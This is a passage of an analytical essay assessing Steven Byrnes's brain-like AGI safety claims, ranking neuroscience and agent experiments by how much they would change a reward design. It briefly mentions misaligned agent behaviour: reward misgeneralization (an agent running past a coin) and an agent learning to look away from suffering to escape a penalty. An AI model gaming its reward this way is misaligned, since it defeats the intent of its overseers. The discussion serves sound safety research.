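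In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) used three games in which cooperation requires the individual to give something up, such as cleaning a river so that apples will grow for everyone. Each agent learned to predict its own reward and then used that model to judge how the others were doing. This resembles Millidge's step from self to other. But the researchers also gave each agent a separate term that made the others' outcomes count in its learning. With that term, agents cooperated even where ordinary self-interested learners failed to. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) likewise describes agents as indifferent to the harm they do unless they have a reward or an internal incentive to avoid it.

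These results favour Byrnes, but they don't properly test Millidge's theory. The agents in the first two studies learned by PPO, the model-free method from the coin experiment, and didn't plan with a learned world model and a learned reward model.

Suppose a model-based agent started to help others after training on a plain task reward. This would count against Byrnes only if the agent helped even when helping reduced its own reward and brought no later benefit, and if it kept doing so through much more training. The strong form of his conclusion about choosing a reward would then be wrong. Developers would still have to write a reward function, but they might get better results by working on how the agent represents people.

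If care for others appeared without anyone aiming for it, developers would be no better at pointing an AI at a goal. The care would be a case of misgeneralization, like the agent that ran past the coin, except that people would welcome the result. An agent that cares about others because they resemble it might care about other AIs but not people.

The matching discovery in animals would be mice that grew up to seek company and look after pups even though researchers had silenced the relevant hypothalamic cells from birth. The obvious explanation would be a second innate circuit that the researchers had missed. If they silenced every plausible candidate and the values still developed, the plan to copy social instincts would fail, because there would be no compact set of circuits to copy. Byrnes's conclusion about choosing a reward would also be weaker, because ordinary learning and upbringing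 would have been enough to produce them in at least one species.

| Finding | Choosing a reward | Pointing at a goal | Generalization | Copying social instincts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An amygdala nucleus proves innate | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands, with one more nucleus to examine |
| The visual cortex is partly pre-wired | Stands | Stands, because developers' goals aren't simple visual features | Stands | Stands |
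| A cortical neuron type is innately tied to a social concept and to reward | Stands, because evolution supplied the link | **Weakens**, because a designer can install a concept together with its value | Stands, especially in unusual cases | Stands, but the search has to include the cortex |
| Dopamine doesn't carry reward-prediction error | Stands | Stands | Stands, though the typical mistakes may differ | Stands |
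| Prosocial values develop without the relevant hypothalamic input | **Weakens**, if no other innate circuit is responsible | Stands | Stands | **Falls**, if no other innate circuit is responsible |
| Model-based agents acquire prosocial values from plain task reward | **Falls** in its strong form | Stands | Stands, and explains the result | Stands as a claim about brains, but developers need it less |

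### When a theory moves its own borders

Reclassifying the medial amygdala would not weaken the safety conclusions. But if Byrnes can move any region that contradicts his anatomical claims into the steering subsystem, no experiment can count against those claims.

He has reclassified regions before, when he cut the share of the brain he says learns from scratch from 96% to "more than 90%". In the changelog to *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, he says he removed the pallidum because parts of it are basically an extension of the brainstem's arousal system. Other parts could be classified either way, depending on where one draws the edge of a learning algorithm. He removed the thalamus because it does more than help the cortex learn, and he didn't want to claim too much. He doesn't present either change as a response to a failed prediction, and both made his claim more modest, so they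 look like ordinary corrections.

Innate smell is a more troubling case, because Byrnes considered reclassifying the medial amygdala when his theory needed a route that avoided the cortex. Reclassifying a region for that reason protects the theory from a result that doesn't fit it.

The more brain regions a theorist may relabel later, the fewer results the theory rules out. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to sort ten regions into learning and steering. If the theorist fixes every label beforehand, the theory allows only one of them. If the theorist may later move up to two regions, it allows 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, or about 5% of the total. With up to five moves, it allows 638, or 62%.

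Changing the definition of learning from scratch could empty the theory of content, just as moving regions could. In *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy*, Byrnes also suggested that the medial amygdala might be a learning circuit that begins as a simple relay. But a relay that passes the smell of a fox to the right output is useful before the animal has learned anything, so by his own definition it doesn't learn from scratch. If he changed the definition to allow such a relay, it would be hard to say how he still differed from people who believe in innate cortical content.

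Limiting how much brain tissue Byrnes may move out of the learning category wouldn't help much. Moving the cerebellum would reduce the learning share by about 10 percentage points but hardly affect his safety argument, since, as he points out, people can live independently without one. A tiny group of neurons that tied a social concept to reward could seriously weaken that argument. Better limits would cover the reasons for a move and its consequences, and Byrnes or his critics could set them in advance.

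1. No part of the six-layered cortex may move. If such an area guides useful behaviour that the animal hasn't learned, the claim about the learned world model has failed there.
2. The reason for a move must include evidence other than the awkward result itself, such as the region's cell types or its origin in the embryo.
3. Each move must come with a new prediction. If the medial amygdala is part of the steering subsystem, for example, its responses to predator odours should develop normally in mice whose smell receptors stay silent until after birth.
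4. No more than two further regions may move in the next ten years. A third would count against the whole map. The exact number is arbitrary, but someone has to choose it before the results come in.
5. No move may rescue a claim about function. If the genome ties a social concept to reward, it has pointed at a concept, whatever anatomists call the tissue.

By these rules, the 2024 changes were acceptable. Moving the medial amygdala would also be acceptable if its cell types and development supported the move.

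### AI that isn't built like a brain

Discoveries about the hypothalamus matter to AI developers only if their machines learn and form motives in roughly the way brains do. If people build AGI differently, a wiring diagram of a mouse's social drives would help explain mice and perhaps humans, but not the AGI. Byrnes expects AGI to be brain-like, but three of his four conclusions don't depend entirely on that.

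The need to choose a reward, and the risk that it will generalize badly, apply to any agent that gets most of its ability from reinforcement learning. Experiments on artificial agents, such as the coin experiment, test both directly. Byrnes treats today's language models as a separate case, but he thinks his argument about undetected lies would apply equally to future ones if their competence came overwhelmingly from reward instead of imitation. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* pointed out that some developers already have one model score another's answers against a written set of principles, which means they are choosing a reward function written in English.

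Specifying a goal may be easier for a developer than for a genome. The genome has to set connections before any learning, whereas a developer can look inside a network after it has learned. Mini and colleagues did this with a maze-solving network and found channels that tracked the location of the cheese. A language model has also learned which words go with which concepts, so a developer can at least ask it to be honest.

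Byrnes doubts that inspecting an AGI's world model would be enough. The model might have millions of entries and would keep changing as the AGI learned. A company that kept pausing its AGI to check the entries might lose to a less careful rival running 100,000 AGIs at full speed. These worries are reasonable, but they concern engineering and competition, so experiments on mice could not settle them.

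Copying social instincts into a machine depends on brain evidence, and the machine must also have a reward function that the copied circuits could fit into. Yoshida and Man's agents had one, but a system that learned only by imitation would not have one.

### Which studies could change a design

A study is worth most to a developer who would act differently depending on its result, so the most surprising result isn't always the most useful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that care will arise by itself. Adding a social term to the reward loses 1 unit of value, while leaving it out loses 20 if care doesn't arise, so adding it is the sensible choice. A perfect test of whether care arises by itself would change that choice only 10% of the time, saving 1 unit when it did, so the test is worth only 0.1 units.

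Now suppose the developer has added the term but thinks it has only an even chance of generalizing as intended. Releasing the AGI would cause a loss of 20 if the term fails, so the expected loss is 10. Holding it back causes a loss of 8, so the developer holds it back. A perfect test of the term would let the developer release the AGI safely half the time, reducing the average loss from 8 to 4. The test is therefore worth 4 units, forty times as much.

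On this basis, the feasible studies rank roughly as follows.

1. **Train model-based agents with simple social rewards.** Researchers could extend the matched-agent experiment by giving the companion needs of its own, and compare a plain task reward with Yoshida and Man's coupling. They should then check whether the agent still helps companions that look unfamiliar, and whether it goes on helping after long training. The results could change which reward a developer uses, whether or not the final AGI resembles a brain. The plain-reward version would also test Millidge's theory at little extra cost.

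2. **Silence candidate social circuits in very young mice.** The cells that become active when isolated mice rejoin their companions are a good place to start. If social values failed to develop without them, researchers would know what to copy first. If the values developed anyway, even with the other candidates silent, developers should stop counting on this plan.

3. **Record a predictor of company and retrain it.** This would show whether the brain's reward rule really uses learned predictions. The answer matters for design because an agent that gets a penalty only when it sees suffering can learn to look away. Byrnes makes this point with a spider: if only the sight of it were unpleasant, people would learn to close their eyes. A penalty that also responded to the belief that someone was suffering wouldn't teach that lesson.

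4. **Map the steering circuits of several species.** Marblestone and Payne plan to finish a male mouse's connectome by the end of the second year and to add three more species in the fourth. Such maps would be more useful once silencing experiments had shown which cells matter, and turning them into a reward function would take longer still.

5. **Search the newborn cortex for social concepts tied to reward.** Of the brain findings considered here, only this one would weaken the conclusion about pointing at goals. But it seems unlikely, and developers can try installing concepts in an artificial agent without waiting for it.

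6. **Settle what dopamine signals, how much of the visual cortex is pre-wired, and where the medial amygdala belongs.** These are good questions for neuroscientists, but no choice of reward depends on the answers.

Byrnes rates the research somewhat differently. He gives four stars to work on reward functions, or five if it concentrates on safety, and three to checking his neuroscience. He takes one star off the checking because it comes close to working out how the brain learns, which he rates at minus five. He fears that knowing this would help people build brain-like AGI before they know how to make it safe. That risk is a reason to put the studies of dopamine and the visual cortex last. He takes off the other star because he is confident that his neuroscience is right, though he admits that he can't justify that confidence. Other researchers needn't share his confidence, and the silencing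 experiments would test one of the claims on which his five-star project depends.
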